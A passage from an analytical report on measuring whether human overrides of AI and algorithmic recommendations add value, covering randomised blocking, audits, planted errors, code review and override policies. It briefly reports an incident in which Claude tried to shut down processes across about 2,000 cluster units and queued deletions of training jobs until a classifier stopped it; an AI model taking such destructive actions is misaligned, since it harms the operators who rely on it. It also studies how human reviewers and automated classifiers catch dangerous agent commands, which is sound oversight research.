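Randomising individual overrides gives the largest sample, but it can mislead when one decision affects the outcome of another. Suppose two similar pairs of boots would each sell 100 pairs at full price. A manager proposes a discount on both, and the experiment randomly permits one and blocks the other. The discounted boots sell 160 pairs, but 40 of the buyers would otherwise have bought the full-price boots, which sell only 60. Comparing the two suggests that the discount added 100 sales, but it increased total sales by only 20.

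The remedy is to randomise clusters of products that customers might buy in place of one another. In Zalando's pilot, the researchers sorted the products into 5,593 clusters, each within a single country. They then put clusters with similar revenue into sets of 32 and blocked overrides in half of each set, so that neither half got most of the bestsellers.

Clusters can't prevent every spillover. Zalando's algorithm is set to meet a revenue target, so it seems to have lowered other prices slightly to compensate when the researchers blocked managers' discounts. The average price across all products in the treatment group fell by 0.3%, even though prices rose on the products that managers had tried to discount. A company with such an algorithm needs to look at all its products to find out what the whole business gains or loses from overrides.

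Spillovers can also pass through the reviewers. A salesperson who sees the model's price on one quote might copy its approach on the next, which would make the control group more like the treatment group. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer found that seeing a recommendation did not detectably change the price the same salesperson entered on the following quote, but people would have more time to learn in a longer experiment.

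Reviewers who notice that the software keeps blocking their overrides may stop proposing them, or exaggerate the ones they propose. Zalando avoided this by not telling its managers about the blocking. An organisation that prefers to be open can tell staff that it will block a random share of overrides, without saying which ones. If the share is small, staff have less reason to change the overrides they propose.

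Some staff will find a way around the block, perhaps by changing the order later. The analyst should still count each override in the group it was randomly assigned to. Moving or dropping these cases would bring back the selection bias that the experiment was meant to remove, because staff will work around the block mainly for the overrides they feel surest about.

### How many overrides, and when to stop

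For two equal groups, a standard formula for the number of overrides in each is

n = 15.7 × (s / d)²

Here d is the smallest average value worth detecting, and s is the standard deviation of the loss across cases. With the constant 15.7, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a true effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose a company spends £25 on reviewing for every override that results, so it wants to detect an average value of £25 per override. If losses have a standard deviation of £200, it needs 15.7 × 8² = 1,005 overrides in each group, or about 2,000 in all. If it randomises clusters of 10 similar products, and results within a cluster have a correlation of 0.05, the usual correction for clustering raises the total by 45%, to about 2,900.

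Randomising authority and then comparing every case takes far more data. If reviewers override 7% of cases, an average value of £25 per override averages out to only £1.75 per case. With the same standard deviation, the company would need about 205,000 cases in each group. This dilution helps explain why Zalando's main experiment found so little across all products despite its size.

Data from before the experiment can reduce how much data the experiment itself needs. In the main Zalando experiment, adjusting for each product's earlier profit cut the standard error of the overall profit estimate from 11.0 percentage points to 2.8. Without this adjustment, the experiment would have needed about 15 times as much data for the same precision. The adjustment didn't make the profit estimate more precise in the pilot, so a company should test it on old data before relying on it.

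The company should also decide in advance when the experiment will end. If it checks the results five times and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, overrides that make no difference will appear to matter about 14% of the time. Using a threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings this back to 5%.

The experiment needs a separate rule for harm that doesn't wait for statistical significance. For example, the company could pause the experiment if any blocked override leads to a loss above £10,000. Someone outside the team running the experiment should apply the rule, since the team may be reluctant to stop.

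The end date has to allow for slow effects, as the pharmacy experiment shows. Outcomes may also take time to appear. A fashion retailer should wait for returns and count what unsold stock eventually sells for, and a lender may need a year or more to see who defaults.

### When blocking could injure someone

A doctor who rejects an AI's recommended dose may be preventing an overdose, and nobody should block that override for an experiment. Blocking overrides may also conflict with the EU's AI Act, which requires someone to be able to override a high-risk system.

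A hospital could still experiment on low-stakes decisions, such as how to word a routine letter or which of two equally suitable appointment times to offer. The results would apply only to decisions of that kind. In Zalando's pilot, for example, the researchers chose overrides that seemed safe to block, and the large gain from blocking them didn't carry over to overrides in general.

Experimenters could also block only the overrides that are less cautious than the recommendation. If an AI agent's monitoring system recommends stopping a command and the reviewer wants to let it run, blocking the override only delays the work. But the cautious option can also do harm. Keeping a patient in hospital exposes them to infection, and detaining a defendant takes away their liberty.

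A hospital could also randomise which overrides get a second opinion. When a doctor proposes an override, it either takes effect at once or goes to a colleague, who can approve or reject it. Every patient therefore gets a treatment that at least one doctor supports. This design measures the value of the second opinion, which may be what the hospital most needs to know, but not the value of the original overrides. It is also unsuitable for emergencies, where waiting could do harm.

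The safest option is to hide the AI's recommendations from doctors. They treat patients as usual while the software logs what it would have recommended, so the AI can't affect anyone's care. If a later test reveals the right answer regardless of what the doctor decided, as a biopsy might, the hospital can score both the doctor and the AI. For most treatments, though, the hospital will see only the result of the doctor's choice. The doctors' disagreements with the AI also aren't overrides, because the doctors never saw its recommendations. Some would have changed their minds if they had, and others might have made a mistake by following the AI.

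## Counting the errors that reviewers let through

An organisation can score every override without learning how many errors got past its reviewers. It needs that number to know whether review works as a safeguard, and how much it could gain from better training or a different kind of check.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Suppose an AI makes recommendations on 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. A cautious reviewer overrides only five recommendations and is right every time.

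| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 0 (false alarms) | 900 |
| AI wrong | 95 (missed errors) | 5 (caught errors) | 100 |
| Total | 995 | 5 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 5 of 100, or 5%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides, here 0 of 900. A company that looked only at the overrides would see a perfect record, because all five were of wrong recommendations, and would miss the 95 errors that the reviewer let through.

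Neither rate is enough by itself. Someone who overrode everything would catch every error, and someone who overrode 5% of recommendations at random would have a detection rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewers in the earlier invoice example caught half of the errors, but their false-alarm rate of 3.3% was enough to lose the company £5,000. At £200 per fix, the cautious reviewer gains the company £1,000, but checking 1,000 invoices costs £1,500, so the company still loses £500. Catching the 95 errors this reviewer missed would have been worth £19,000.

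A company that knows roughly how often the AI is wrong can use the override rate to estimate the largest share of errors its reviewers could be catching. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers who override 3% of recommendations can't be catching more than 30% of the errors.

### Auditing a random sample of accepted cases

The most direct way to estimate missed errors is to draw accepted cases at random and have someone establish the right answer for each. Suppose the company audits 200 of the 995 accepted invoices and finds 19 errors, or 9.5%. That implies about 95 missed errors among all accepted invoices. The true error rate among them could plausibly be from 6% to 14%, which puts the detection rate between about 3% and 8%. An audit of 200 invoices is therefore enough to show that the reviewer misses nearly all errors.

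Rare errors require much bigger audits. The table shows how many accepted cases an audit needs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and how many it needs to estimate the error rate to within about half of its true value.

| Errors among accepted cases | To find at least one | To estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 140 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
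| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |

The auditors' own mistakes also matter more when errors are rare. If one accepted case in 1,000 is wrong and auditors wrongly flag 1% of the correct ones, an audit of 3,000 cases will find about three real errors and raise about 30 false alarms. Someone else should check every flagged case. Auditors should work blind, like the expert reviewers described earlier. If they rely on the same AI, they may repeat its mistakes.

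A company can get more from an audit by checking a larger share of the risky cases. Suppose reviewers accept 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 of which the AI marked as uncertain. The company audits 300 from each group and finds 15 errors in the uncertain sample and none in the other sample. This suggests that the uncertain group contains about 50 missed errors. But the other 9,000 recommendations could contain up to about 90, because finding no errors in 300 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1%.

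Reviewing only the cases that look important can't give an overall error rate. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors pick significant pieces of work at AI companies and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI help. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. This tests whether people understand the work well enough to catch errors, but it doesn't measure how many they have missed.

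### Inserting known errors

An organisation can also plant errors in the recommendations and count how many its reviewers catch. The number it needs to plant doesn't depend on how rare real errors are. If reviewers catch 5 of 100, the detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 2% and 11%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this sort using Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it acts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the command shown in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

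Testers blocked only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding a person who checked everything would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The article doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The test may also understate how careful people are in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for turning the classifier on by default.

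Planted errors can also make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder, and frequent planted errors can keep them more alert than rare real ones would. Planted errors may also be easier to spot. Suppose reviewers catch 10% of planted errors and have caught five real ones. The company would estimate 5 / 0.10 = 50 real errors. If reviewers catch real errors only half as often as planted ones, the estimate should be 100. The best planted errors are therefore copies of the AI's real mistakes, inserted into normal work at unpredictable times. They also need a safeguard that removes any the reviewer accepts.

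Even a realistic test may measure what reviewers can do rather than what they usually do. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight people achieve, which can be lower because of cost or negligence. They also propose looking back at defects found later to see how much human and automated review each had received. Such retrospectives cover real errors, but only those that somebody eventually noticed.

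Clinicians in the kidney diagnosis trial described earlier did much better than Anthropic's testers, almost never giving up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. But they had committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion, and this result leaves out the cases in which neither they nor the AI had the right diagnosis. A doctor on a busy ward who sees the suggestion first might not do as well.

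### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People may check less carefully when they expect the AI to be right. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so each had a right answer. Recruiters worked with no AI or with one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or always right. They knew how accurate their AI was, and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The analysis left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

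| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the worse one, and followed its advice much more often. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the result could equally mean that a visibly unreliable AI made people more careful.

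The evidence is weak for the headline finding that recruiters did better with the worse AI. The difference in right decisions was one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. On a 10-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the worse AI's advantage was about 0.2 points and borderline statistically significant.

The follow rates and accuracy also imply approximate detection rates. Recruiters seem to have caught about half of the better AI's errors and nearly all of the worse AI's, while overriding about 22% of the better AI's correct recommendations and 31% of the worse AI's. People who were right 72% of the time unaided probably didn't catch nearly every error, so these figures are only rough. The difference in detection rates supports the idea that people check a better AI less. That isn't a reason for a company to buy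 a worse one, because the 85% AI would have beaten both groups by about 10 points if nobody had overridden it.

### Why a first-week result may not last

Reviewers' behaviour can change as they get used to an AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of giving people an AI's advice into two parts:

effect after repeated use = immediate effect + habituation effect

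The *immediate effect* compares people getting the advice for the first time with people who have never had it. The *habituation effect* compares people who have had it all along with those first-time users, at the same date. If advice immediately raises accuracy by 5 points and habituation lowers it by 8, a trial in the first week will find a benefit, but the advice will eventually leave accuracy 3 points lower than it would have been without it. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, dealt with changes of this kind.

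They model three ways reviewers might change: they might increasingly agree with the AI whether or not it is right, start ignoring it after seeing it make mistakes, or learn when to trust it. Growing agreement can be particularly deceptive. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer initially accepts 80% of its recommendations regardless of whether they are right. The reviewer's accuracy is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. If the reviewer comes to accept 95%, accuracy rises to 86%, but the detection rate falls from 20% to 5%. A manager who tracked only accuracy would think the reviewer was improving.

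Randomly showing the advice in half of each reviewer's cases doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers then get only half the exposure they would have in normal use. In this example, a long trial would pick up only half of the 12-point change. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose giving some people the advice throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it also shows whether using it has weakened reviewers' skills. But in simulations of growing agreement, this design needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when habituation was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak.

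This research is theoretical and assumes that the AI stays the same. There are some signs of both habituation and skill loss elsewhere. In Anthropic's test, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain this, although people who click through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. Reviewers need those skills to find errors in AI-written code.

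### What approvals and interruptions show

AI companies have published figures on how often people intervene, but few on how often they should have intervened. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Users evidently push back when they have a plan to consider. But neither figure shows how many errors they caught or missed, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most of the permission requests may have been safe.

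Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped approving individual actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. That may be right, but they could also be interrupting more because they give Claude Code harder tasks.

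Treating every interruption as a caught error would greatly exaggerate the detection rate, because many interruptions have other purposes. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude did this sorting, and Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying conversations for privacy reasons.

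eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an OpenAI finding that more than half of its agents' successful tasks, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention. This suggests that people still contribute a lot to long tasks. However, it covers only successes, so it can't show how often people failed to step in and the task went wrong. Bodkin and colleagues add that an intervention rate doesn't distinguish someone who understands the code from someone who just keeps asking for changes until it runs.

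### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before the change becomes part of the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company's technology chief had told the developers to double their output with AI. By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

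| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests each month as before, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, and the automated reviews may have caught errors that people used to catch. We can't tell from a silent approval alone whether the reviewer missed an error or even read the code carefully.

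Similar patterns appear outside the company. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for changes written without AI. Bodkin and colleagues found that people in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output grew.

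He and colleagues also looked for signs that more errors were getting through. The *revert rate*, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since people would probably have reversed many changes that visibly broke the product.

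Revert rates are much weaker evidence about errors that are hard to see. Roughly,

revert rate = rate of errors let through × share that people notice and reverse

Suppose errors rise from 4 to 8 per 100 changes, while the share that people notice and reverse falls from 50% to 25% because fewer people read the code. The revert rate stays at 2%. Developers also often fix a bug without reversing the original change, and a security flaw may stay hidden for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain.

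The study found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were less likely than others to be reverts of earlier changes, but this doesn't show that they were less likely to need reverting themselves. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers audit a random sample of changes that nobody commented on, alongside some that received a full review.

### A reviewer who could stop a rare disaster

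A reviewer might override nothing for years and still be worth employing, if one override could prevent an enormous loss. The expected value per year is

value = actions reviewed × chance that an action is disastrous × detection rate × loss avoided − cost of review

The cost of review should include delays and false alarms as well as the reviewers' time. Suppose an agent proposes 200,000 actions a year, and one in a million would cause a loss of £20 million. With no safeguards, the expected loss is 0.2 × £20 million = £4 million a year. If reviewers spend 10 seconds on each action and their time costs £60 an hour, their time costs about £33,000 a year in total. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's test, although real disasters could be easier or harder to spot.

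| Safeguard | Disasters stopped | Expected loss avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 13.6% | £543,000 |
| Classifier alone | 89.0% | £3,559,000 |
| Reviewer added to the classifier | 0.6 points more | £23,000 |

Without the classifier, even these inattentive reviewers would be worth about 16 times what they cost. Yet they would stop a disaster only about once in 37 years. In most years, the company's records would contain no disaster, and the average value added would be a loss of £33,000. An analyst who relied on those records would recommend getting rid of the reviewers.

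With the classifier in place, the same reviewers would cost slightly more than they save. That conclusion is uncertain because it depends on six commands that the testers blocked and the classifier would have allowed. But it shows why a company should measure what reviewers catch that its other safeguards miss. If the reviewers and the classifier tend to miss the same things, adding their separate detection rates would count the same protection twice.

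The chance of a disaster is usually the hardest number to estimate. A year of 200,000 actions with no disaster is compatible with a rate 15 times higher than the one assumed here. Near misses are more common and can help narrow the range. Anthropic describes an incident in which the classifier stopped Claude as it tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A company can count such attempts, estimate what each would have cost, and work out how likely the remaining safeguards were to stop each one. It should then report the value of review under low, middle and high estimates instead of a single figure. If a loss could bankrupt the company, avoiding it is worth more than the expected loss.

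Reviewing fewer actions may also make reviewers more useful. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. If the same were true of this company, reviewers could spend a full minute on each of the 1,600 irreversible actions for about £1,600 a year. However, the estimate relies on Claude's classifications of single actions, and several actions that look reversible can do permanent damage together. The company would still need to audit some of the actions that people no longer review.

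Reviewers who almost never have to act also need practice. An occasional drill with a planted disaster can show whether they notice it, know how to stop the agent, and can do so before the damage is done.

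## Deciding who may override what

An organisation can usually permit some kinds of override and block others, provided that staff or software can tell the kinds apart before the outcome is known.

### The break-even rule

A class of overrides is worth permitting if the expected gain from the right ones exceeds the expected harm from the wrong ones plus the cost of review. Let p be the share of overrides that are right, G the average gain from a right one, H the average harm from a wrong one and c the review cost per override. The organisation should permit the class if

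p × G > (1 − p) × H + c

which is the same as

p > (H + c) / (G + H)

In the invoice example, where each fix gained £200 and each spoiled answer lost £500, more than 71% of overrides must be right if review costs nothing. Checking the invoices cost £18.75 for each of the 80 overrides, which raises the break-even point to 74%. Only 62.5% of the overrides were right. (The review cost belongs in the formula only if blocking the overrides would save it. If staff have to check the invoices anyway, c is zero.)

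The 80 overrides may include a type worth keeping. Suppose half stopped payments the AI would have made, and half released payments it would have held.

| Override | Right | Wrong | Share right | Value before review costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a payment | 34 | 6 | 85% | +£3,800 |
| Releasing a payment | 16 | 24 | 40% | −£8,800 |
| All | 50 | 30 | 62.5% | −£5,000 |

If the company let staff stop payments but not release them, it would gain £3,800 instead of losing £5,000. It should also estimate G and H separately for each class, since stopping a fraudulent payment probably saves more than releasing a genuine one.

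With only forty overrides, the long-run share of right decisions among the stopped payments could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%, so even this class might only break even. The company should use its best estimate for now and keep collecting evidence, perhaps by blocking a small random share of the overrides. It also needs a separate estimate for any class of overrides that might prevent a rare disaster.

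### Judging a reviewer's track record

A company might prefer to give override authority to its best reviewers. Suppose half of a team's overrides are right on average, and one reviewer has been right in 14 out of 20. A reviewer whose long-run rate was only 50% would still do at least this well about 6% of the time. In a team of 20 such reviewers, there is a 70% chance that at least one would have a record this good.

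The usual remedy is to pull each reviewer's score towards the team's average, by adding some imaginary cases in which the reviewer performed exactly as well as the team. If the team's average counts as 40 cases, 20 of them right, the estimate is

(14 + 20) / (20 + 40) = 57%

This is well below the break-even point of 71%. Under these assumptions, the chance that the reviewer's long-run rate is above 71% is about 1%. The same method also helps reviewers who have been unlucky, since one with 6 right out of 20 gets an estimate of 43% instead of 30%.

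The number of imaginary cases should depend on how much the reviewers really differ in skill. If all reviewers were equally good and had each made 20 overrides, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An observed standard deviation of 13.5 points implies that the team's average should count as about 40 cases. At 18 points, it should count as about 11, and the reviewer's estimate would rise to 63%.

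When the average counts as 40 cases, a reviewer who is right 85% of the time needs about 64 overrides before their estimated accuracy passes 71%. Many reviewers will never make that many, and even the bail judges, with about 600 cases each, were hard to rank. Reviewers may also get cases of different difficulty, so the fairest comparison is between people who handle similar work. Most organisations will find it easier to identify good classes of overrides than good reviewers.

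### Four remedies tried on old forecasts

In their 2006 working paper, Fildes and colleagues tested four ways of improving managers' adjustments, using the later data that they had held back from the four companies:

- **Halving every adjustment.** This is a form of *damping*, which means applying only a fraction of the change the reviewer asked for. It adapts a rule from Blattberg and Hoch, who recommended averaging a model's forecast with a manager's independent one.
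- **Fitting a correction.** This is the reweighting described earlier alongside the slope test, with weights estimated from older data.
- **Dropping the smaller half.** The software's forecast stands wherever staff wanted only a small change.
- **Removing half of the wrong-sided adjustments,** chosen at random.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average percentage error and the second is the median.

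| | Manufacturers, raised | Manufacturers, lowered | Retailer, raised | Retailer, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 32.3 / 21.0 | 52.6 / 19.2 | 30.3 / 26.1 | 35.2 / 28.0 |
| Staff's forecasts | 42.5 / 21.7 | 29.8 / 18.3 | 47.7 / 41.8 | 23.6 / 19.4 |
| Halve every adjustment | 38.1 / 18.1 | 49.3 / 16.9 | 38.5 / 31.1 | 27.8 / 23.2 |
| Fit a correction | 32.9 / 18.9 | 28.6 / 18.4 | 27.4 / 21.1 | 18.9 / 11.8 |
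| Drop the smaller half | 45.1 / 20.0 | 36.0 / 18.4 | 47.3 / 35.6 | 27.0 / 21.3 |
| Remove half the wrong-sided | 35.0 / 18.0 | 28.6 / 17.0 | 40.0 / 32.9 | 21.7 / 18.0 |

Banning small adjustments did not generally improve accuracy. The average error stayed almost the same for the retailer's raises and increased in the other three groups. The median error fell for raised forecasts, but a ban on small changes does not prevent the very large raises that caused the worst errors. It also removes small cuts that were in the right direction. Saving time is a better reason for a ban. At the manufacturers, it would have spared staff about 3,700 of their 7,405 adjustments, and Fildes and colleagues suggest using that time to work out the direction of the larger ones.

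Halving helped with raises but hurt the manufacturers' cuts, increasing their average error from 29.8% to 49.3%. The direction of this result is believable, because these cuts needed almost no correction. The size is not. Halving an adjustment puts the forecast midway between the software's figure and the staff's, so its error can't exceed the average of their two errors. If the researchers had averaged over the same forecasts each time, the result could not have been above about 41%. They left out the most extreme errors before averaging, and seem to have left out different forecasts for different methods. (The median error of the halved cuts actually fell, but the researchers attribute this to just one of the three manufacturers.)

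The fitted correction did best overall. Davydenko and colleagues also recommend a correction based only on the adjustment, a method they found simple and robust. In the pooled study, Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias improved adjusted forecasts too.

The fourth remedy depends on hindsight, so it only estimates what better information might be worth. With half of the wrong-sided raises removed, raised forecasts still had a higher average error than the software's, so staff needed to make smaller raises as well as have better information about direction.

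### Limits by direction and size

The table suggests a simpler policy of blocking raises and allowing cuts. This would have given the manufacturers an average error of about 31%, roughly the same as with the fitted correction and lower than the staff's 36%.

However, percentage errors are biased against raises, so a company should check such a policy with another measure. Davydenko and colleagues describe a consumer goods company with 254 products. Its staff's raises looked useless because average percentage error went from 26.0% to 26.1%. A measure without that bias showed that the raises had reduced error by about 12% and the cuts by about 20%, so banning raises would have made the company's forecasts worse.

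A limit on very large raises might do more good and less harm. At the manufacturers in the four-company study, the median raise was 20% of the software's forecast, but the mean was 58% because a few raises were enormous. A company could ask for a second approval of any raise above 100%, which would affect few forecasts but include many of the potentially disastrous ones. Requiring approval is better than banning such raises because large adjustments were more often in the right direction than small ones. The four-company study did not test such a limit.

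### Reasons and second approvals

The forecasting systems at three of the four companies had a field for notes on adjustments, but staff used it only occasionally and could not explain their past adjustments from their notes. Fildes and colleagues propose requiring people to choose a reason from a list, which might discourage small changes based on unreliable information. They cite work by Goodwin to support this idea but did not test it at the four companies. Even if requiring a reason discourages no one, it lets the company apply the break-even rule to each reason separately.

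A second approval can improve a class of overrides that loses money. Suppose a colleague checks all 80 invoice overrides, and approves 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 45 right and 12 wrong:

value added = (45 × £200) − (12 × £500) = +£3,000

The overrides previously lost £5,000, so the second check is worth £8,000. At 10 minutes per check, the checks cost £400 in total. But if the colleague approves everything, the company pays £400 for nothing. The colleague should therefore look at the invoice before learning the first reviewer's decision, and the company should record how often the two disagree.

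Getting a second opinion on every case is expensive. Wolczynski and colleagues note that having two radiologists read each image improves accuracy, but that concerns about cost have prevented its wide adoption in the United States. Checking only the overrides is much cheaper, but it can't catch the errors the first reviewer accepted.

An organisation can also use software to choose which overrides need review. At Zalando, ranking price overrides by predicted profit helped identify the valuable ones, but the evidence for blocking the low-ranked ones was mixed. Sending low-ranked overrides to a colleague would be safer than blocking them automatically.

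### Advice in place of authority

Reviewers can contribute information without having the final say. They submit the figure they want, and a formula sets its weight. The fitted correction works this way, and a hospital model could too, by taking a doctor's judgment as one of its inputs. This suits reviewers who know something useful but tend to overreact to it.

A company can also leave the decision with its managers and give them better advice. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes how the fashion retailer Zara did this with software that recommends price cuts for clearance sales. A pilot in 2008 had increased revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010, managers often ignored the recommendations. They had previously set prices based on how quickly stock would run out, and they kept doing so even though their goal was now revenue. In countries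 where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to clear the stock was associated with a 2.3% increase in the probability that a manager would depart from the recommended price.

Zara chose to let managers keep overriding the software's recommendations, and changed the display instead. It first showed them the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this did not significantly change how often they followed the recommendations. It then added a reference point to help them judge whether a figure was good. With both changes in place, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4%.

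Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also report higher revenue, but Zara did not introduce the changes at random, so they may not be the cause. Following the software more often is an improvement only if the managers' departures from it were doing harm, and the pilot is some evidence that they were.

Wolczynski and colleagues propose another option for systems that advise people who have already formed an opinion, in which the AI gives advice only when it is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the expert's time. In tests that combined real data with simulated behaviour, this added more value than always giving advice, and generally avoided making the expert's decisions worse. This approach requires data on how each expert decides and responds to advice, which few organisations have.

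### An AI reviewer with limited permissions

Some companies may have another AI adjust their forecasts. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at the travel company Trip.com. TimesFM, a general forecasting model, produces the baseline, and an agent based on a large language model revises it for holidays and other events.

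The agent can't alter past sales or the baseline. It can change the forecast only through a few permitted operations, such as multiplying the figures for a range of dates by a number or replacing the figures for particular days. Under its instructions, it must give evidence and a confidence rating for each change, and leave the forecast alone if the baseline already accounts for the event. Some ratings are fixed, at 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree and 0.3 when a change rests only on a user's instruction. The software logs every change.

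Liao and colleagues tested the system on ticket sales for one Chinese air route. During the 2026 Spring Festival, the baseline had an average percentage error of 263%, largely because its forecasts stayed near the pre-holiday level of sales. The agent reduced the error to 33%. Prophet, an older forecasting method that was given holiday information, had an error of 156%.

Much of this improvement may not have needed an agent. For the Spring Festival, the agent replaced the baseline with sales from the same days of the previous year's festival, which a simple rule could have done. Over a longer 126-day period, the agent had the lowest error on all four holidays, but its average error in tickets was slightly higher than Prophet's (185.7 versus 182.9, in rescaled units), so it must have done worse on ordinary days.

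The agent can also look up lessons from its earlier forecasts. Using them increased its error from 12.4% to 13.2% in one week and reduced it from 8.0% to 5.2% in the next, but two weeks are too few to judge whether the feature works. The study didn't compare the agent with human planners. The permissions are still a useful model for human reviewers, who could work with the same protected baseline, required evidence and log. A company would also need to score the agent's changes the same way as a person's, since an AI can count a promotion twice just as a planner can.

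### Authority that makes people willing to use the AI

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. The break-even rule leaves out this effect, which can make overrides that lose money worth permitting.

Suppose each planner who uses an AI's forecasts saves the company £1,000 a month. Half of the planners use the AI if they can't change its forecasts, and three-quarters use it if they can, but each planner's changes cost £200 a month. The average saving per planner is 0.5 × £1,000 = £500 if changes aren't allowed and 0.75 × £800 = £600 if they are. Allowing changes is worthwhile as long as they cost less than about £333 a month for each planner who uses the AI. People in the experiments valued even a small amount of control, so the company could limit the losses by allowing only small changes. This argument for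 overrides applies only if planners can choose whether to use the AI.

The extra willingness to use an algorithm that can be overridden may not last. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) had 300 participants play firms competing on price. One group set prices themselves, a second could hand pricing to an algorithm for a whole game, and a third could adopt the algorithm but override its price in any round. Participants adopted the algorithm more often when they could override it, but adoption fell over the five games in both groups that had the algorithm. The paper partly attributes this decline to repeated overrides.

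The algorithm in this experiment was useful only if people stuck with it. It charged the price that maximized the two firms' combined earnings, and if a rival undercut it, it charged a low price in the next round as punishment. If both firms kept the high price, each earned 120 points per round. A firm that overrode the algorithm to undercut its rival earned 180 points in that round but only 30 in the punishment round, a net loss of 30 points compared with keeping the high price. Scoring only the first round would have counted the override as a success.

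By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. That was bad for the firms but would have been good for their customers, so whether these overrides added value depends on whether the analyst counts losses to the firms or to their customers.

### Corrections that people resent, evade or outlast

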